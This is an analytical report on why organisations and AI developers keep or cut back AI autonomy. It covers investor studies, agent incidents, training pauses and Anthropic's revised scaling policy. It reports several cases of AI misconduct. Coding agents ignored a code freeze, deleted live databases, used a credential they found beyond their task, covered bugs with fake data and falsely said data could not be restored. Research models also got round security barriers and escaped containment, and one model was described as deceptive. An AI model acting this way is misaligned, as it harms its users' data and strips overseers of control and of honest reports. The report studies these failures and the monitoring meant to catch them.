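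Meta dropped its ranking in April 2026 after press reports about it, and Amazon ended its own in May, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*.

### What investors reward

Executives would have a reason to exaggerate what their agents can do if investors rewarded any company that announced AI plans. Academic studies find little sign of this. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) examined 526 announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. The average share return over three days was −0.176%, which would cost the owners of a €20 billion company about €35 million. *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* (Kurter and Bhatti) examined 138 announcements by 53 large British companies between 2019 and 2023 and found a slightly positive effect that could easily be due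 to chance.

The European reaction was less negative when a company named a specific technology or a specialist partner. This fits the theory of costly signals, since a named product or partner is harder to fake than a general plan. Reactions were also less negative after the release of ChatGPT, so results from older announcements may understate how favourably investors respond now. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* states that markets have begun to reward companies that adopt AI and penalise those that lag, but its data end in 2018. CFO Dive describes an AI start-up's analysis of 275 annual reports, which found that shares performed better at companies with detailed AI strategies. This is only a correlation, and successful companies may have more to report.

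Companies also seem to listen when investors dislike a plan. In *Market Feedback about Emerging Technologies*, Cao, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) found that firms adjusted their investment in AI and green technology after seeing the market's reaction to their announcements. Their tests suggest that managers were learning from investors, rather than both groups just responding separately to the same facts. A company that cuts its AI spending because investors disliked the plan is doing the opposite of escalating. However, these studies all concern announcements or spending, and investors might react differently to news that a company had removed its human reviewers.

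### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had given himself 30 days and was posting about his progress. Gizmodo reports that by the fourth day the agent had begun to overwrite the app on its own to fix bugs. On the eighth day, according to TechTarget, Lemkin wrote that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day" and had covered up bugs with fake data.

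Lemkin told the agent to stop changing the code, but it then deleted the app's live database. The database held records on 1,206 executives, according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin recovered the records himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that the company introduced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, and began automatically separating test databases from live ones. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit should have separated the databases earlier, but its statement does not suggest that it knew of similar deletions, and it began fixing the problem within days.

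Lemkin's conduct is closer to escalation. He had put more than a week of work and over $600 into the project and made it public, and he carried on after the agent misbehaved. But he had tried to reduce the agent's autonomy by ordering the freeze, and Replit gave him no reliable way to enforce it. His enthusiasm explains his persistence at least as well as past spending does, because the sum was small for a business and he had praised the agent for producing a prototype within hours and said using it was more addictive than any video game.

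On 18 July Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but also that he was "back at it" and being more careful with restore points. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces the second post. Continuing with better backups can be a sensible way to learn what a tool can do. The mistake was giving an agent that was already ignoring instructions access to the live database.

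PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its database in April 2026. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the software when it had trouble with a login. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups.

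OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy and later recovered the missing data.

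Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, says he created the key to manage web addresses and had no idea it could delete data. If so, he gave the agent access to the live database by accident, and the case does not meet the condition that the people deciding knew of bad news. His post lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agents ignored instructions, including a fault that a member of Cursor's staff acknowledged in December 2025, but he does not say he knew about them before the deletion.

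Crane had lost his customers' data and consulted lawyers, so he had reason to blame his suppliers, but one of his complaints is still important. He writes that Railway's users had been asking for keys with narrower powers for years, and that Railway promoted a way to connect AI agents to its service the day before the deletion. If that is accurate, Railway is more likely than PocketOS to have gone ahead despite a warning. But a request for a feature is a weaker warning than a report of lost data, and Railway could have promoted the connection just to win new customers.

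Carelessness is easier to correct than escalation. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the key if it had known what the key could do, so a list of what each key could do might have prevented the deletion. A manager who was escalating a commitment would have left the key in place even after seeing the list.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that shows customers their spending. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage.

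In its public reply, Amazon blamed a user's error in setting access permissions, which it said could have happened with any tool. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage. But it began requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

Both accounts of the cause could be true, because a permission that is too wide does no harm until someone uses it. Suppose one action in 100,000 misuses such a permission and causes an outage. An engineer who takes 100 actions a day would cause an outage after nearly three years on average, while an agent that takes 5,000 a day would cause one after about 20 days. Permissions that were safe enough for people may therefore be too wide for an agent, even if the agent makes no more mistakes per action.

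In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the conflicting accounts. The Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document. The earlier version listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents that began in the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was removed before the meeting to discuss them. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

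According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. An engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the error spread too far. The company also denied a report that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). On Amazon's account, the tool did not have too much autonomy, because a person made the change and failed to check the tool's advice.

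Amazon had a commitment to defend, because it had promoted Kiro to its own engineers over rival tools that some of them preferred, according to Gizmodo. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that the outages also raised doubts inside the company about autonomous assistants. If the first version of the internal document was right, managers had months of bad news while they were pressing staff to use AI more, which would be the best evidence of escalation in any of these business cases.

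Amazon's response is evidence against this, because it added peer review after the December outage and, if CNBC is right, more checks on critical changes in March. Someone may have deleted the reference to AI to protect the AI programme, or because further investigation did not support the claim. Amazon's technical reports on each incident since the third quarter of 2025 would help to show which.

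Some engineers instead blamed job cuts for the rise in incidents, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon disputed this. Job cuts can leave fewer people to check what AI tools do, but a company may make them to save money in future, regardless of what it has already spent.

### Klarna brings back some people

The Swedish payments company Klarna made bolder public claims about AI than most companies. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the total. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do every job people do, and had an AI-generated copy of himself present the company's results.

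In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began a trial of remote human agents, and he said customers should always be able to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

The reversal was partial. Klarna had kept several thousand outsourced human agents all along, as heise online's *After AI offensive* points out, and it hoped the people in the new trial would eventually replace those agents. A spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". By early 2026, its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

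Still, Siemiatkowski admitted the mistake himself, though he had made the promises. If leaders persist to hide a poor first choice, such admissions should be rare. He may have had little left to hide, because customers could judge the service for themselves. He could also present human help as good for the brand, which made the change look less like a retreat. Klarna has not said when its managers first noticed the fall in quality, so they may have put off the decision for some time.

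### Trust that grows with use

Users often give an agent more autonomy because they get used to it, without having made any promise or announcement. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt it more. Use of automatic approval rose gradually between a user's first 50 sessions and their 750th, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust builds steadily.

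Much of this trust seems justified. Users see how the agent performs on their own work, and they can test software before releasing it. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that people were following the work. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent also limits itself to some extent, since it stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

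Anthropic concludes that people give its models less autonomy than the models can handle, which is the opposite of the worry about escalation. The company stands to benefit from that conclusion, and it used its own AI model to judge whether tasks had succeeded.

Another weakness of comparing new and experienced users is that people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent. Those who remained would then be more trusting than newcomers even if nobody had changed their mind. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it published in February had averaged about five a day. Following the same people over time would show how much individuals change.

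Long experience also reveals little about rare disasters. If an agent destroyed a live database once in 5,000 sessions, the share of users who had never seen it happen after 750 sessions would be

e^(−750/5,000), or about 86%.

Most of them would trust the agent too much, but they would not be escalating their commitment, because they would have had no bad news. This would resemble the normalisation of deviance at NASA, except that NASA's engineers could see the damage after each flight. Companies can correct for this excess trust by pooling reports from many users, because a disaster that few individual users ever see will occur regularly among thousands of them.

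Users who stop approving each action may also be giving up a check that had already stopped working. Anthropic reports in its announcement about automatic checking that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to think harder about plans. In the company's test, paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. Asking a person to approve every action as well would have added almost nothing in that test, because the testers stopped only six commands that the automated check would have allowed.

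But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, which removes the weak check without adding the stronger one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, such as actions that can delete a company's database.

### Have companies become more cautious?

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys businesses about their use of AI agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, compares the July and August results. The first three rows below cover only organisations that use autonomous agents:

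| Response | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Let agents change live systems on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year | 75% | 56% |
| Same answer, among people with the final say on buying AI | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's own tools for testing agents | 31% | 59% |

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked for organisations with autonomous agents. If the July group was about as large, a fall from 75% to 56% would be very unlikely to be due to chance alone. People with the final say on purchases made up 53% of the August group, compared with 44% in July. But they were more in favour of unreviewed changes in both months, so their larger share should have raised the August figure slightly.

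A more serious problem is that VentureBeat surveyed a different group of volunteers each month. The last row of the table suggests that the two groups differed, because the share of businesses using one company's testing tools is unlikely to have almost doubled in a month. If August's respondents came from different kinds of business, they may have been more cautious all along. The fall in Dataiku's measure of confidence, from 41% to 31%, makes a real change more plausible, but that survey also covered different people each year.

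Even the August figures do not show businesses giving agents unlimited control. Of the organisations with autonomous agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards allowing them.

Businesses had reasons to become more careful. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that at least one AI agent or feature had passed its tests in the previous year and then failed in front of customers. If those were the organisations that went back to human approval, they were learning from their failures. If the organisations that had spent most on their agents were slower to go back after similar failures, that would be evidence of escalation. VentureBeat could test this by surveying the same organisations repeatedly about their failures, their spending and what they let their agents do.

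Suppliers are also making it easier to run agents without human approval. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic checking would become the default for new sessions in most of its apps on individual and team plans. It said it would email the administrators of larger businesses before changing their default. In some organisations, agents may therefore gain autonomy because nobody changed a setting, regardless of what the organisation has spent or promised.

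## Do the leading AI developers hold back when tests go badly?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after models under test took unauthorised actions. OpenAI also shelved a model that did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Two years earlier, some OpenAI employees complained that the company set a launch date first and then hurried the safety tests to meet it.

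### Two versions of GPT-4o that went ahead

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which became the main model behind ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that July that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A company representative told the newspaper that the team had squeezed the tests into one week but had had enough time. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before Google's event, and a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Its safety report, published that August, rated persuasion a "medium" risk, low enough for release under the company's rules.

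If the employees are right, the developer shortened its tests because of a launch date and a rival's event. But the tests apparently produced no bad news before the launch, so the case does not meet the second condition for escalation. Hurried testing can be as dangerous as ignoring a bad result, because the bad result may not appear in time. If each day of testing has a 10% chance of revealing a serious fault, the chance of finding it is 52% after one week and 89% after three.

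OpenAI had more warning before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

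OpenAI followed the users' ratings and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In its review the company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let testers' judgement block a release even when measurements looked good.

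The users' ratings had the same weakness as a passenger's opinion of a smooth ride, because people rewarded what pleased them immediately. OpenAI seems to have misread the evidence rather than escalated a commitment. It had not announced the update in advance, so it had no promise to keep, and it could easily reverse the decision because the older version was ready to use. Neither GPT-4o case was mainly about autonomy, since people mostly used the model to answer questions, but both show how much weight OpenAI gave to incomplete tests and vague doubts when it wanted to launch.

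### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

The newer models can work alone for hours or days, and OpenAI stopped work on them several times:

| Time in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early July | Staff access to a long-running model | The model got round limits on what it could reach | New tests, further training and a monitor that can pause a session |
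| Summer | Two weeks of some training | A break-in at another company, and a new model's hacking ability | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | No live internet access, and a faster way to halt a job |
| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI released a later model in November |

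OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical problem. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a security barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way past. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past episodes with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

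OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. That is weak evidence on its own. If the model had caused one serious incident every two months before the repair, and the repair did nothing, the chance of three quiet weeks would still be

e^(−21/60), or about 70%.

The replays are better evidence, but they covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

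Four weeks later OpenAI announced a larger pause. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Early results also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

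OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If managers saw those signals and let the work continue, the company was slow to act on bad news. But the signals may have gone unread in a log, in which case nobody had yet decided to ignore them.

The new safeguards did not prevent another incident on 20 September, when a research model got online from an environment meant to keep it offline. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch failed. In August OpenAI had said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. Staff were then to pause the activity unless they could show within another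 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The two and a half hours can't be compared exactly with these targets, because the model may have been online for some time before a monitor detected it.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that these models have been trained without live internet access since the work resumed, and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

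OpenAI had therefore trusted repairs that turned out to be incomplete, as Waymo did with its repairs for closed freeway lanes. Overconfidence explains this at least as well as a wish to protect past spending. The summer pause also covered models meant for release, while the September incident involved a research model, so the work that went wrong may not have been work that OpenAI had paused.

### One Astra released, another shelved

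Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Less than four weeks later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had rated critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

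OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

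OpenAI may have treated the two models differently because their tests revealed different problems. A critical rating measures how much harm a model could do, and a company can reduce that risk by limiting who may use the model's hacking abilities. A model that ignores limits is much harder to restrict. If this explanation is right, OpenAI applied a sensible standard both times.

A commercial explanation also fits. GPT-6 Astra was the start of a new generation, while GPT-6.1 was an improvement on a model customers already had, so shelving it cost OpenAI much less than shelving Astra would have. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for an improved model. OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1, and a company influenced by sunk costs would have wanted to release it, but much of that work could presumably go into its successor. Outsiders could begin to choose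 between the explanations if they saw GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6.1's scores on the same alignment tests, along with the pass mark OpenAI had set beforehand.

### The pressures to carry on

OpenAI released two cheaper GPT-6 models on 22 September, two days into its second training pause and the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 (Hof, 2026, *More agents go rogue*). The pause applied to training and evaluation, so OpenAI could still compete for customers with models it had already finished.

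Rivalry gives each company a reason to keep any pause short. OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Companies also compete for government contracts. In late February, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models because of a dispute with the company. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

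Both companies were also preparing to go public, and Anthropic has since done so. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. A long halt would weaken the claim of fast growth, and a serious accident would probably weaken both claims.

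Money already committed is a weaker reason to resume training than it may seem. A developer that has leased computers for $20 million a day owes $220 million for 11 days whether it trains or pauses. The cost of an 11-day pause is what the developer would have earned by finishing training 11 days sooner, minus the value of anything else the computers did in the meantime. In September OpenAI had so little computing power to spare that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. If it could have used idle training machines to serve customers, pausing would have cost less than the lease suggests.

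Competition to solve famous problems adds a different pressure. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce solutions to hundreds of problems. Other mathematicians can check a proof, so these results are much better evidence of ability than a rehearsed demonstration, but they don't show whether the models obeyed their instructions while working.

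A developer can win this contest without releasing anything, so it has one less reason to rush out a product. But models do better on hard problems when they keep working for days without a person stepping in. The Erdős model had that persistence, which also led it past security barriers. A company that wants to announce the next famous proof therefore has a reason to give its internal models more autonomy, even if it is very careful about releases.

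### What employees fear

Mills bases her article on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

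OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. Neither reply contradicts the employees' account, because a company can add safeguards and still have too few.

Two dozen people who chose to speak to a reporter cannot establish what most staff think, but others have expressed the same worry publicly. More than 1,100 employees of four companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The leaders of these AI companies have plainly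 heard their employees' objections, unlike the NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch without hearing those of the engineers.

The employees who have spoken openly mostly blame competition. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September to warn that AI could kill everyone within the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with him. Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners, but eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he feared even a careful company could come to accept greater risks rather than fall behind. Another researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. These reasons concern the future, so they would apply just as strongly to a developer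 that had spent nothing so far.

### Autonomy inside the company

Withholding a model from the public limits who can use it, but not necessarily what it may do without a person checking. A developer might refuse to sell a model but let 1,000 copies of it write and run code on the company's own computers all night. No customer could misuse that model, but it would have far more autonomy than a public chatbot whose user reads every answer. It would also work close to sensitive systems, perhaps including the ones that train and monitor AI models.

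Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it and another model, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, so its unavailability to customers is not a sign of caution. In the risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

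Company rules have tended to focus on release. OpenAI's published governance framework covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every internal run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all such use of GPT-6 Astra. Its safety overview of Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. These changes reduce models' autonomy inside the company, because a monitor that can interrupt a model makes it easier for someone to stop an action.

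Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse and let the developer shut down every copy at once. But as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Far fewer people would be looking for faults like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which became obvious within two days of the model reaching the public. And a company that cannot sell an expensive model can get value from it only by giving it more work.

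### Is a pause de-escalation or a signal?

OpenAI's pause in September was de-escalation in the sense used here, since the company reduced its activity after bad news and then resumed training with less access to the outside world. The pause was also a good way to signal responsibility when the company was about to face investors and regulators. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as apparently competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing so much that they lose customers.

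OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 delay a day before both its developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives, so the timing looks like a signal too. But Beaumont notes that the Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. By delaying, OpenAI also gave up the chance to present a new model at its conference.

In August, when OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that became public in late July. If "several weeks" is accurate, the pause had probably begun before Anthropic made its earlier statement. A company that paused mainly to impress people would have announced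 the pause at once. But if the pause had already begun, the statement gave outsiders a misleading picture of how much Anthropic's own incidents had worried it.

A pause is better evidence that a developer is careful when nobody outside knew about the incident that prompted it. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that after a widely reported incident 90% of them pause, as do 60% of the others, who want to look responsible. The chance that a developer that pauses is careful is then 90 ÷ (90 + 60), or 60%. If nobody outside has heard of the incident, perhaps 80% of careful developers would pause but only 10% of the others. If such a pause later came to light, the chance would be 80 ÷ (80 + 10), or 89%.

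To judge a pause, outsiders would need to know what work continued during it. A developer that halts one large training run but uses the same computers for several smaller ones has given up less than its announcement suggests. Outsiders would also need to see conditions for resuming that were written down before the pause began. OpenAI said in September that it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the company as the only judge of whether it had met its own condition. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI ended the pause three days later. The documents behind that decision would show whether test results had improved or the company had resumed simply because enough time had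 passed.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that pauses should be predictable and verifiable rather than "ad hoc", and that companies needed to use the time to add preventative controls. Internal records would help to show whether companies had done this. The records could include how many copies of each unreleased model are running, what those copies can access, and how often someone steps in.

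Outsiders would also need to know about every time a developer carried on after a bad test result. Companies have good reason to announce that they stopped, but much less reason to disclose that they carried on. If a developer stopped after one bad result in 20 and published only that one, it would appear to stop every time.

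## What helps an organisation step back in time?

An organisation can step back from a failing AI system without giving it up. Keil and Montealegre, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review, count any reduction in commitment, including a change of direction, as de-escalation. A company that goes back to requiring human approval for its agent's actions has de-escalated by this definition.

Teaching people about sunk costs may not be enough to help an organisation step back. Charles Dorison and Ariella Kristal tried explaining to observers why a leader was right to stop a failing project. Dorison says in Georgetown University's *Research Explores How to Maintain Trust When Pivoting From Failing Projects* that this did surprisingly little to preserve trust in the leader.

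### A pledge made in advance

A precommitment is a public pledge, made in advance, to change course if a stated condition is met. *Precommitment can allow decision makers to maintain trust when de-escalating commitment* (Kristal and Dorison, 2024) reports nine experiments with 7,759 people in total. Participants had more trust in leaders who cut back a failing project if those leaders had made such a pledge beforehand. The effect held for entrepreneurs and established leaders, for consumer products and infrastructure, and among followers and outside observers. It appeared in ratings of integrity and in choices with money at stake.

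The pledge helped less when leaders promised only some vague future action or did not tie it to a concrete event. Dorison gives the example of a manager who promises to change a marketing strategy if advertising sales have not reached a certain level after three months. He adds that the pledge need not be binding, but that putting it in writing can help managers avoid spending more on a failing plan.

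Leaders who stop seem to go back on their word unless they had pledged to stop. Such a pledge protects their reputation for integrity but probably does less for their reputation for ability. If a manager chose a poor supplier, switching reveals the poor choice, whatever the manager promised beforehand.

These results show how observers judge leaders, but not whether leaders who make pledges stop sooner. In Dorison's earlier work with Umphres and Lerner, people escalated about as often in private as when a partner could see their decision. If something other than fear of losing trust kept those people going, a pledge that protects trust might not have stopped them.

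Kristal and Dorison found that pledges could also reduce followers' confidence and motivation at the start of a project. In *Essays on Precommitment*, Kristal (2022) found something similar for personal goals. In five experiments with 2,280 people, participants thought worse of someone who relied on precommitment than of someone who relied on willpower.

The theory of costly signals predicts the opposite reaction. Suppose a team pledges to restore human approval publicly if its agent falls short of the standard, and that doing so would cost it $200,000 in lost business. A team that is 95% sure its agent will meet the standard expects the pledge to cost $10,000, while a team that is only 50% sure expects it to cost $100,000. The confident team can afford the pledge more easily, so careful observers should take it as a good sign. A manager who makes such a pledge may have to explain this reasoning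 to the staff.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a pledge of this kind in September 2023, when it became the first AI company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

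At first, the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival bringing on a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could loosen them if any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is quite likely in a close race.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It kept its existing safeguards but changed what it promised for the future:

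| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No pledge to pause |
| Security against theft of models by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | Anthropic must argue that risks are acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Industry should make a "strong argument" once a model could fit two years of AI progress into one |
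| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

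Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because passing it would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any organisation that measures for itself whether its pledge has been triggered has the same incentive.

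Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pledge, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny. But they had already thought the company was unlikely to really pause, and on balance they preferred that it be honest about this than make a promise it would not keep. A less forgiving participant in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

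The leaders in Kristal and Dorison's experiments gained trust by doing what they had pledged. Anthropic withdrew its pledge, and the reaction suggests that withdrawing a pledge can damage trust more than never making one, at least among people who had relied on it.

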